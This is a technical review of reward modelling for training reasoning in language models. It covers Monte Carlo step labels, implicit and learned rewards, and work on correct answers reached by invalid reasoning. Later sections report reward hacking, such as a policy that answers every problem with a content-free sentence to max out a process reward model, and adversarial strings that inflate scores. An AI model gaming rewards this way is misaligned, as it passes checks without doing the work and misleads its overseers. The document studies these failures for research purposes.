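A complete response is either right or wrong, so a perfect reward model would output only 0 and 1. Real reward models give intermediate scores because they can't check everything. In the earlier table of 1,000 responses, 450 of the 500 sound traces and 150 of the 500 unsound ones had correct answers. A reward model that could detect soundness but couldn't check the answer would score sound traces 0.9 and unsound ones 0.3. These scores are unbiased estimates of the chance of a correct answer, but they are wrong as estimates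 of soundness, which is 1 for sound traces and 0 for unsound ones.

The verifier's mistakes also carry over into the scores. If the errors are random, the scores converge to FP + J × P(correct), by the formula for the average observed reward.

### Balanced classes and missing prompts

When few responses pass, developers sometimes discard most of the failures so that the reward model trains on equal numbers of each class. If 10% of responses pass, keeping all the passes and one in nine failures raises the base rate from 0.1 to 0.5. It also multiplies the odds for every kind of response by 9:

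s / (1 − s) = 9 × q / (1 − q)

| True chance of passing (q) | Score after balancing (s) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

Dividing the odds by 9 undoes the shift and gives q = s / (s + 9 × (1 − s)). Giving each remaining failure a weight of 9 during training has the same effect. In general, the factor is the share of passes kept divided by the share of failures kept. The correction matters when a developer treats the score as a probability. It isn't needed for picking the highest-scoring response, because balancing doesn't change the order of the scores.

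Fixing the ratio of correct to incorrect solutions separately for each prompt is harder to undo. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) chose two correct and six incorrect solutions to each question before labelling their steps. An outcome reward model trained on such a set would learn a base rate of 25% for every question. This divides the odds of a correct solution by 27 on our easy prompt (p = 0.9) and multiplies them by 3 on the hard one (p = 0.1). To correct the scores, one would need to know each prompt's success rate. Sun and colleagues also picked the solutions that were least alike, so neither the correct nor the incorrect solutions were a random sample.

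If a developer drops prompts whose success rate fell outside some range in an earlier test, the target for the remaining prompts stays the same, but the reward model has to extrapolate to the missing ones. Dropping uniform groups changes the target too. With groups of eight, it raises the hard prompt's average pass rate in the training data to 0.176, as before, so the reward model's scores for that prompt will be too high. The simplest remedy is to train the reward model on uniform groups as well, although they don't help GRPO. A developer who has already deleted them can recalibrate the scores on a fresh random sample of responses.

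### Why correct responses alone are not enough

If every training label is 1, a model that scores everything 1 has the lowest possible loss. More elaborate methods run into the same problem, because the frequency of a response among the correct ones depends on two things:

P(response | correct) = π(response) × P(correct | response) / p

In the prime-number example, two thirds of the correct traces list the primes and one third use another method. One policy might list the primes in 60% of its attempts, always succeeding, and use the other method in 40%, succeeding three times out of four. Another might list the primes in 70% of its attempts, succeeding six times out of seven, and use the other method in 30%, always succeeding. Both produce correct traces in the ratio 60 to 30, but listing is the more reliable method only for the first policy. To tell the two policies apart, a developer needs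 to see the failures or know how often the policy tries each method.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, has the same requirement. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, start from a standard result about a policy that maximizes a reward r with a KL penalty of strength β:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here π_ref is the reference policy that the penalty keeps the model close to, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

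r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

Examples from π* determine the reward only relative to π_ref, and only up to a constant for each prompt. The learning rule raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers. Without this lowering, it could raise the reward of every answer without limit.

The RARO method trains a critic to pick out the expert's answer from a pair. An earlier version judged one answer at a time, but as the policy approached the expert's level, the critic could only guess, and training became unstable. RARO beat the best alternative without a verifier by 8.2 percentage points on the mathematics set DeepMath, and it nearly matched training with a verifier on the number puzzle Countdown. The critic's reward measures resemblance to the expert's answers, so mistakes in those answers carry over to the policy.

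### Monte Carlo step labels

A process reward model scores each step of a trace. Paying people to label steps is expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo labels instead. They cut a trace off after a given step and have a model, often called a completer, finish it N times. The value of the step, v, is the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from that point. If M of the N completions reach the right answer, M/N is an unbiased estimate of v.

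M/N is a biased estimate of whether the step is valid. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model trained on these labels estimates the completer's potential to reach the answer. This potential, the step's value, can overstate or understate its validity. Suppose a trace on the prime-number problem lists the primes but leaves out 19. If the completer rechecks the list and repairs it in 40% of completions, this invalid step has a value of 0.4. A valid first step towards a solution that the completer can never finish has a value of 0. More completions make M/N more precise but don't bring it closer to validity.

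Many developers turn the count into a yes-or-no label by calling a step correct if at least one of its N completions succeeds. A step with value v is then labeled correct with probability 1 − (1 − v)^N.

| Value of the step | Passes with 8 completions | Passes with 64 completions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | nearly always |

With eight completions, a step from which the completer fails nine times out of ten still passes with probability 0.57. More completions make the rule more lenient. As their number grows, the rule comes closer to passing every step from which the completer has any chance of reaching the correct answer. That includes nearly every step, because language models give almost every continuation some probability.

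### Disagreement with human labels

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared labels from the any-success rule with human judgments from PRM800K. With seven Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters as completers, the labels agreed with the human ones on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.1%, less than a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. Larger completers don't solve the problem, probably because they fail less often after valid steps but also recover more often from invalid ones.

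The labels depend on the choice of completer. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen model and a Llama model label the same 1,000 solutions. The two gave the same label to only 79% of steps, and agreed less on longer solutions. A step's validity doesn't depend on which model continues from it, so at least one of the two labels is wrong for the other 21%.

Ding and colleagues studied where labelling errors occur, using four completers and 3,400 human-labelled solutions from ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. On questions that a completer rarely solved, its labels tended to place the first mistake too early, because it also failed after valid steps. The stronger Qwen completer's labels placed the mistake too late mainly on questions it usually solved, where it could recover from mistakes. The Llama completer's late labels were spread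 more evenly.

Because these labels mark some flawed reasoning as correct, a reward model trained on them learns to do the same. Xie and colleagues trained one on raw Monte Carlo labels. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, it recognized 92.7% of the flawless solutions but found the mistake in only 33.2% of the flawed ones.

Existing reward models also have trouble with solutions that contain a mistake and its correction, which reasoning models often produce. Yang and colleagues tested three reward models on solutions with correct final answers. The models accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions without any mistake, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those with a corrected one. One likely reason is that training commonly ignores all steps after the first mistake or counts them as wrong.

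### Cleaning the labels

Several methods compare the value of a step, v, with the completer's success rate on the whole question, v₀. Sun and colleagues accept a step if v / v₀ is above 0.5, a threshold they chose after examining 1,000 human-labelled steps. A step with a value of 0.1 passes on a question with v₀ = 0.05, because it doubles the chance of success, but fails on a question with v₀ = 0.9, because it lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.1. The any-success rule would treat both steps the same way.

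Sun and colleagues also replaced the count of successes with one that weights each completion by its log-perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, arguing that counting is unreliable when N is small. M/N is already unbiased without weights, because the completer produces completions in proportion to their probability. The weights introduce a bias whenever correct and wrong completions differ in average log-perplexity.

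The resulting labels were still useful. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on about 50,000 steps and used it to choose among 128 solutions that Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, generated for each MATH problem. Accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 56.2% for a reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels, 51.6% for a majority vote and 48.8% for a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier Monte Carlo data set.

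Ding and colleagues use the same ratio as a soft label, min(v / v₀, 1), for steps close to the apparent mistake, and they label only questions that the completer usually solves. With a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, this raised the F1 score on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. This F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones, so a model can't score well by accepting everything.

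Xie and colleagues clean the labels in two stages. First, a language model reads each successful completion and discounts it if a later step corrects the step being labelled. They then train a reward model, replace every label that differs from the model's score by more than a threshold, and train again. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. GPT-4o, prompted to find the mistakes, scored 61.9. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Alibaba trained on a much larger set of Monte Carlo labels filtered with a stronger model, scored 73.5.

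The second stage assumes that a large disagreement between label and score usually means the label is wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the first stage, but in their own comparison about three in ten labels still differed from the human labels. The procedure also misses mistakes that the labels and the reward model share, because these cause no disagreement.

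The practical benefit was smaller than one would expect from the F1 scores. Xie and colleagues used their reward models to choose among eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on four benchmarks. Reward models trained on raw labels gave an average accuracy of 71.5%, lower than the 72.7% from taking Qwen's most likely answer. Training on cleaned labels raised accuracy to 75.9%, but a majority vote, which needs no reward model, scored 75.8%.

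Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model judge each step instead of using completions. They counted a step as wrong if it built on a mistake, and as right if it corrected the mistake or started a sound new approach. These labels are meant to measure each step's validity directly, so their errors come from the judge. On a test of individual steps, the resulting reward model had an F1 of 82.8, compared with 76.8 for the best existing one. OpenAI's o1 helped label that test, which may favour a reward model trained on a similar judge's labels.

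### Implicit step rewards

PRIME, a method from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), derives step rewards from verdicts on whole responses. It trains a language model π_φ so that the reward

R(y) = β × log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y))

is high for responses that pass and low for those that fail. The loss is the same cross-entropy as for an outcome reward model, with the score s = 1 / (1 + exp(−R)). The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so R is a sum with one term per token. Each term, β × log(π_φ(token) / π_ref(token)), serves as that token's reward.

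The claim behind the method is that the sum of the first t token rewards measures how promising the response is at that point:

sum of the first t token rewards = β × log E[exp(R(y) / β)]

where E averages over the reference model's completions of those t tokens. To see why, note that exp(R / β) is π_φ(y) / π_ref(y). Averaging over completions from π_ref cancels their probabilities and leaves the ratio for the first t tokens.

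This identity holds for any two language models, provided π_ref can produce everything that π_φ can. It would hold even if π_φ were untrained, so it doesn't prove that the token rewards track correctness. Whether they do depends on how well R has learned the verdicts. The exponential gives the most weight to the completions with the highest reward, so the sum can be high when success is possible but unlikely, much as with the any-success rule. The completions also come from the reference model, and the policy being trained may continue differently.

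R also cannot give calibrated probabilities. Because the probabilities under π_φ sum to 1, exp(R / β) averages 1 over the reference model's responses. If 90% of those responses are correct, the average reward of the correct ones is at most β × log(1/0.9), or 0.105 × β. With β = 1, a reward of 0.105 corresponds to a score of only 0.53. The reward can still rank responses to the same prompt, but comparing rewards across prompts is misleading.

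Xie and colleagues also tested two versions of EurusPRM, a reward model of this implicit type. The two versions had average F1 scores of 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, similar to the score of the reward model trained on raw Monte Carlo labels. On GSM8K, they classified only 42% to 44% of flawless solutions as correct. These scores may understate how well the models rank steps, because the test requires a cut-off between right and wrong steps, and implicit rewards have no natural cut-off.

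### Learning a reward from agreement with experts

R-AIRL, from *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), learns a reward from expert traces without a verifier. A critic that simply separated expert traces from the policy's traces could do so by writing style. R-AIRL therefore sorts the traces by their final answers:

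- The positive set contains the expert traces and the policy's traces that reach the same answer as the expert.
- The negative set contains the policy's traces that reach a different answer and copies of expert traces with errors inserted.

Both styles now appear in both sets. For each token, the critic outputs the probability D that the trace belongs to the positive set, and the reward is log(D / (1 − D)).

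Agreement with the expert is still a check of the final answer, and Fanconi and colleagues concede that it "can miss latent errors or penalise partially correct traces". Every token also gets the label of its whole trace, so the valid opening of a wrong solution counts as negative. If the critic trained only on the policy's traces, D would estimate the probability that a trace with a given opening ends in the expert's answer, which is again a value. The corrupted copies push D towards detecting invalid steps, but adding them and the expert traces also changes the proportion of positive and negative examples, so D isn't a calibrated probability of success under the policy.

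Fanconi and colleagues compared R-AIRL with ordinary fine-tuning on the expert traces, using three models and three data sets. The best of three versions of R-AIRL did better in seven of the nine combinations. On GSM8K, the gains were 13.8 to 15.7 percentage points. The other four gains were 1.7 to 2.5 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. Picking the best of three versions also favours R-AIRL.

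The versions differ in how many tokens receive their own reward. Scoring only the last token worked best in seven of the nine combinations. Scoring every token was less stable. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4% when the critic scored every token, compared with 85.8% when it scored only the last. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. In some runs, the learned reward rose without any lasting gain in accuracy.

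After training, choosing the response that the critic scored highest out of 16 beat choosing one at random in 26 of 27 settings. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted single errors into correct GSM8K solutions, the best critic's reward fell most sharply within seven tokens of the error in 86.1% of cases, compared with 56.0% by chance. These errors resemble the corrupted traces that the critic trained on, so natural mistakes may be harder for it to find.

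### Probability rewards and their correction

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reference answer but uses no checker. After the policy writes its reasoning, a program replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer and computes the probability the policy gives to each token in the reference answer. The reward r is the average of these probabilities.

Multiplying the token probabilities instead would give the chance that the policy writes exactly the reference answer after this reasoning. If there is only one acceptable wording, this chance is an unbiased estimate of the exact-match reward. But a single unlikely token can make the product very small. Yu and colleagues compare the token probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The second product is five times the first, while the mean rises only from 0.537 to 0.55. The mean is more stable, but it isn't the probability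 of any event. Using the product instead of the mean lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

The reward r also depends on how easy the answer is to guess from the question. To remove this influence, Yu and colleagues compute r′, the average probability of the same answer when the policy gives it without any reasoning, and use

corrected reward = r − r′, limited to the range from 0 to 1

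The target is now the improvement that the reasoning brings, measured as r − r′ with negative values set to 0. If r′ is 0.3 and four responses have r = 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their corrected rewards are 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0. Setting negative values to 0 introduces its own bias, since the last two differences are −0.1 and −0.2.

Without the correction, accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower on TheoremQA and 2.4 points lower on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. Yu and colleagues didn't test the two parts of the correction separately, so it isn't clear which one helped. All responses to a prompt have the same r′, so GRPO would cancel the subtraction, and only the limit at zero could change the advantages.

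RLPR averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for training with a rule-based verifier. Its advantage was larger on general questions, where rule-based verifiers reject many correct answers.

### When the policy trains against the learned score

A reward model learns from the responses of one policy, and training then changes that policy. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the policy's responses become increasingly unlike those in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

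For example, suppose 100 of a policy's 1,000 responses use numbered steps, and 90 of those are correct because the policy mostly numbers its steps on problems it knows well. A reward model that relies on numbering gives these responses a score of 0.9. Training against that score teaches the policy to number its steps on every problem. If 60% of its responses are then correct, the score is 30 percentage points too high, although it was unbiased for the original policy. Gupta and Joshi cite PRIME for the finding that a fixed process reward model loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds. PRIME therefore keeps updating its reward model with new verdicts.

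Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review also lists a collapse on GSM8K from 71.11% to 31.16%. These figures, from *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), are the final scores of two models trained separately from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model trained with a verifier's reward reached 71.11%, and the one trained on the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 31.16%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy there was no collapse, and the corresponding scores were 92.33% and 92.00%.

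Agrawal and colleagues also scored responses with a second process reward model not used in training. The model trained on step scores averaged 0.51 on the reward model used to train it but only 0.03 on the independent one. A model trained with their method, VeriGate, averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Fewer than 2% of either model's responses had correct answers, so the higher training score didn't reflect greater accuracy.

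In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a learned reward comes from style. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, using only a process reward model for the reward. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

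They then had the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The original policy's average was 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395). This figure comes from a single process reward model, although Gupta and Joshi give it as evidence about such models in general. The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed low. Rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed the scores given by a larger Skywork reward model, which suggests that the policy had learned wording that its reward model scored especially highly.

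The failure was more extreme with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Within 100 steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward model is meant to detect the first mistake, and a sentence with no mathematical content contains none. Before training, Tiwari and colleagues had searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 but failed on the Qwen model. Resistance to this kind of attack therefore didn't predict whether the policy could exploit the reward model in training.

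VeriGate limits the damage by using the process reward model only when every response in a group fails verification. When a group contains both correct and incorrect responses, it uses ordinary GRPO with the verifier's rewards. This restriction alone raised the collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter result from 31.16% to 71.00%. VeriGate also replaces the product of step scores with a separate advantage for each step, based on the scores of that step and all later ones. Accuracy on GSM8K was 72.10% with both changes and 67.7% with only the second.

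Agrawal and colleagues argue that step advantages are harder to exploit because shifting or rescaling all of a prompt's scores leaves them unchanged. GRPO already has this property for rewards on whole responses, so the property can't fully explain the difference. The gains over ordinary GRPO were modest. The small model's average over six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8%, and about two thirds of that gain came from one set of competition problems.

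## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning

Suppose a trace for the prime-number problem counts 1 as a prime and lists 18 instead of 19. The two mistakes cancel out, the total is still 77, and the trace passes the answer check. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee good reasoning, and "good" can refer to three separate properties:

- Validity: every step is true or follows from earlier steps.
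- Sufficiency: a reader can work out the answer from the trace alone.
- Causal importance: the model's answer depends on the trace.

The trace with 1 and 18 is invalid but sufficient, because its numbers add up to 77. A trace that consists only of "First I list the primes, then I add them" is valid but insufficient. A flawless derivation has no causal importance if the model has memorized the answer and would have given 77 without it.

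### Why answer checks may favour valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers also rewards valid reasoning. They assume that a valid reasoning trace is more likely than an invalid one to end in a correct answer, because pretraining has taught the model enough facts and logic. They call this assumption the Logic Prior.

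The success rate is then p = wα + (1 − w)β. In a large group, GRPO's average advantages are

valid traces: (1 − w) × (α − β) / σ

invalid traces: −w × (α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative. The theorem concludes that GRPO makes valid traces steadily more common.

In the earlier table of 1,000 responses, w is 0.5, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, so sound traces get an average advantage of +0.61 and unsound ones −0.61. The assumption is equivalent to a positive covariance between soundness and correctness on the prompt, which also makes the selection gap positive.

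Advantages differ widely among the unsound traces. The 150 that reach the correct answer each get +0.82, the same as a sound trace with a correct answer. The average for unsound traces is negative only because the other 350 reach a wrong answer and get −1.22 each.

### When the assumption fails

The theorem describes a single update and treats α and β as fixed, but training changes both. The gradient of the success rate has three parts:

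∇p = (α − β)∇w + w∇α + (1 − w)∇β

The model can earn more reward by writing valid traces more often, by reaching correct answers from valid traces more often, or by reaching correct answers from invalid traces more often. Wen and colleagues expect the last of these rates, β, to fall during training as spurious correlations disappear, but the reward pushes it up.

For example, suppose 20% of traces are valid and reach the correct answer 90% of the time, 10% use an invalid shortcut that always gives the correct answer, and 70% are invalid and always give a wrong answer. Then α is 0.9 and β is 0.125, so the assumption holds. But the shortcut gets an average advantage of +1.60, compared with +1.38 for valid reasoning. If training eliminates the traces that always fail, every remaining invalid trace uses the shortcut. β then rises to 1, which is higher than α, and GRPO favours invalid reasoning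 over valid reasoning.

Whether α exceeds β also depends on how a valid trace is defined. Wen and colleagues count a trace as correct only if it contains the logic needed to reach the answer, so α is close to 1 almost by definition. If a trace counted as valid whenever it contained no false step, α could be lower than β, for instance when long derivations hit the length limit and short guesses don't. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α can also fail to exceed β because of biases and falsehoods learned in pretraining, and that GRPO would then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

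Even where the assumption holds, the training signal eventually runs out. Wen and colleagues repeated an existing training run on Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, the GRPO variant, and had another model judge the traces. After about 400 steps, the success rate on most of the mastered training questions was close to 1, so their groups no longer affected the update. Yet on half of these questions, about 30% or more of the correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. The share of correct answers with valid traces had risen throughout training, on both easy and hard questions, as the theorem predicts.

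### Counting only valid solutions

The same paper applies this distinction to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a model. Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace), which counts a response only if its answer is correct and its trace is valid. If D of G responses meet both conditions, the estimate for one problem is

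1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each trace three times.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up as k grew on pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts reaches the correct answer. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every K up to 1,024. Some of the original model's success over many attempts therefore seems to have come from guessing.

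The advantage didn't appear on MATH-500 or AMC23, another competition set, where the original model could also find valid solutions with enough attempts. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. For a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, further reinforcement learning gave no clear advantage on AIME at large K.

The AIME result depends on the judge. Its instructions list missing steps as a type of error, so it may reject terse but valid solutions. This would widen the gap if the original model writes more of them. Checking three times reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. However, Wen and colleagues inspected some of the original model's rejected solutions by hand and agreed that they contained serious errors. In one, the model assumed that a rhombus was a square.

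### Traces that the answer doesn't need

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes the trace, the trace's validity has no effect on whether the answer is correct. On such prompts, α equals β, and the reward doesn't favour valid traces. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this on many tasks. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles and problems, and tracked two properties.

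To measure causal importance, they cut each trace off after k tokens and forced the model to answer. They recorded p_k, the probability of the answer that the model had given after the full trace of T tokens. The score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is

CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the answer is already as likely before the trace as after it, CIR is close to zero.

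To measure Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), GPT-4o-mini inferred the answer twice from a trace with the answer removed, once with the question and once without. A trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same result, even if that result is incorrect. Neither score measures whether the steps are valid.

Training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in its prompt.

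Yu and colleagues then trained separate models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, these models were on average 5.3 points more accurate than models that wrote traces. On the other tasks, writing a trace improved accuracy by 18 points. These results support the explanation that the traces deteriorated where the model didn't need them. On the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

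The models were small, and their traces were at most 1,024 tokens long. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally improved for the 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models with longer traces might behave differently, especially on problems they can't solve without writing out the steps.

Two remedies worked in these experiments. One was to fine-tune the model on a few traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both scores had been near zero, 64 traces were enough to raise the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with more traces.

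The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding one generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR just by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces after removing paraphrases of the question. The gains remained. However, a trace with false steps can still earn both rewards if the answer depends on those steps and a reader can follow them.

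### More accurate answers with more factual errors

A model's reasoning can become less valid even as its accuracy improves. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's reasoning traces for 10,178 medical exam questions. They used two traces per question and kept only traces with the correct answer. On 1,273 test questions from the same source, MedQA, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 84.1%.

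They then split one trace per question into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step in isolation. After training, the share of steps with a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after, it rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Averaged by question, the second increase was 12.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.2 to 14.1).

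In one example, both versions of the student chose the correct option, but the trained one confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. Checking only the chosen letter can't catch such a mistake, because a model can choose the right letter while making false claims about the other options.

The increase is well established, but its size is uncertain. Two clinical experts each labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and both found an increase of about 13 points over all questions. With other judges and instructions, the increase ranged from 7.7 to 19.8 points. It remained when Kimi-K2.6 wasn't given the answer key and when another model rewrote the steps to swap their tone. A step counts as wrong if any claim in it is wrong, so these figures overstate the share of individual claims that are false.

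The student didn't simply copy the teacher's errors, since the teacher's traces on the test questions had errors in 17.3% of steps, a lower rate than the student's before training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without having the knowledge to support each claim. Two exceptions fit this explanation. Mistral-7B, a much weaker student, made fewer errors after training (49.1% of steps, down from 56.5%), probably because it still had basic knowledge to gain. The error rate also barely changed on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions whose short explanations are closely tied to the answer.

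The trace still helped determine the student's answer after training. The probability of that answer before any reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64 with training, and the answer became fixed later in the trace. Causal importance therefore probably rose while validity fell, so monitoring only CIR could miss the decline in validity.

Jiang and colleagues found that filtering by correct answers didn't prevent the decline. They didn't train a student on unfiltered traces for comparison, so their study doesn't show whether filtering caused it.

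### Training on deliberately wrong traces

Accuracy would give some warning of wrong reasoning steps if those steps always damaged a model's answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested whether they do by pairing correct answers with deliberately wrong traces. Each question came with a text containing the answer, and each trace named the type of question and then picked out the relevant facts. To make the wrong traces, a program substituted an incorrect type and irrelevant facts.

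The table shows accuracy on new questions after fine-tuning.

| Student and questions | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
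| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Wrong traces did better than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, though one of those differences was three questions out of 376. Correct traces did better in the other four, by 2.7 to 8.2 points. The results show that a student can learn to give correct answers from traces with false steps, but the validity of the steps may still matter.

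The students probably didn't need the traces. Training without traces beat training with correct ones in five of the seven rows, so the model could usually find the answer directly in the text. A trace of about 40 words that names a category and quotes a fact also contributes much less to reaching the answer than pages of mathematical derivation do.

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces went with correct answers in the two small student models trained on wrong traces. They found no significant association and concluded that trace correctness and answer correctness are independent. That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant result can mean the test was too weak to detect a link.

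Flawed traces can be useful in mathematics as well. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on traces from successive stages of their reinforcement learning run. Traces from later stages produced more accurate models, even when the judge had found errors in those traces. A trace with one false step may still contain many useful steps.

### Justifying a known answer

When the model gets a question wrong, STaR shows it the correct answer and asks it to write reasoning that leads there, a step called rationalization. STaR then trains the model on this output as if the model had never seen the answer. This design nearly guarantees that the traces pass the filter, because the model only has to repeat the answer it was shown.

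In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training on traces written by a model that had been shown the answers. They had Qwen3-8B write two sets of traces for the same 935 mathematics problems. It wrote the first set without seeing the answers. For the second, they gave it the answers and asked for reasoning that arrives at them. Every trace in both sets ended in the correct answer. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

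The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. It scored 95.1% after training on traces written without the answers, but 78.9% after training on traces written with them, a difference of 16.2 points (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 19.2). The gap was 27.2 points on AIME problems and zero on the easiest level of MATH-500. When the researchers shortened the traces written without the answers to match the length of the others, the model still scored 95.0%, so length did not cause the gap.

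The instruction caused most of the drop in accuracy. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, accuracy was 90.7%, which recovers 11.8 of the 16.2 points lost. Lee and colleagues call this about two thirds, though it is closer to three quarters. Accuracy was 93.7% and 94.3% with two more neutral prompts that also showed the answer.

Of the traces written towards a known answer, 47% stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of the others. Training only on the early-answer traces gave 64.2%, and training only on the rest gave 86.2%. Deleting the line in each early-answer trace that first stated the answer raised the result from 64.2% to 88.8%.

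Lee and colleagues didn't check whether the steps were valid, and deleting one line would hardly repair a false derivation. Their result is better evidence about whether the reasoning produced the answer, since the answer came before the reasoning. A student model that learns to state the answer first won't have one yet when it faces a new problem. Part of the loss came from an increase in responses that never reached an answer, from 0.4% to 7.4%.

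In all eight models tested, from four families, training on traces written towards a known answer led to lower accuracy than training on traces written without the answer, by 1.2 to 29.8 points. Training on traces written without the answer still lowered accuracy in four of the eight models, by 2 to 12 points. The largest of these drops was in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces.

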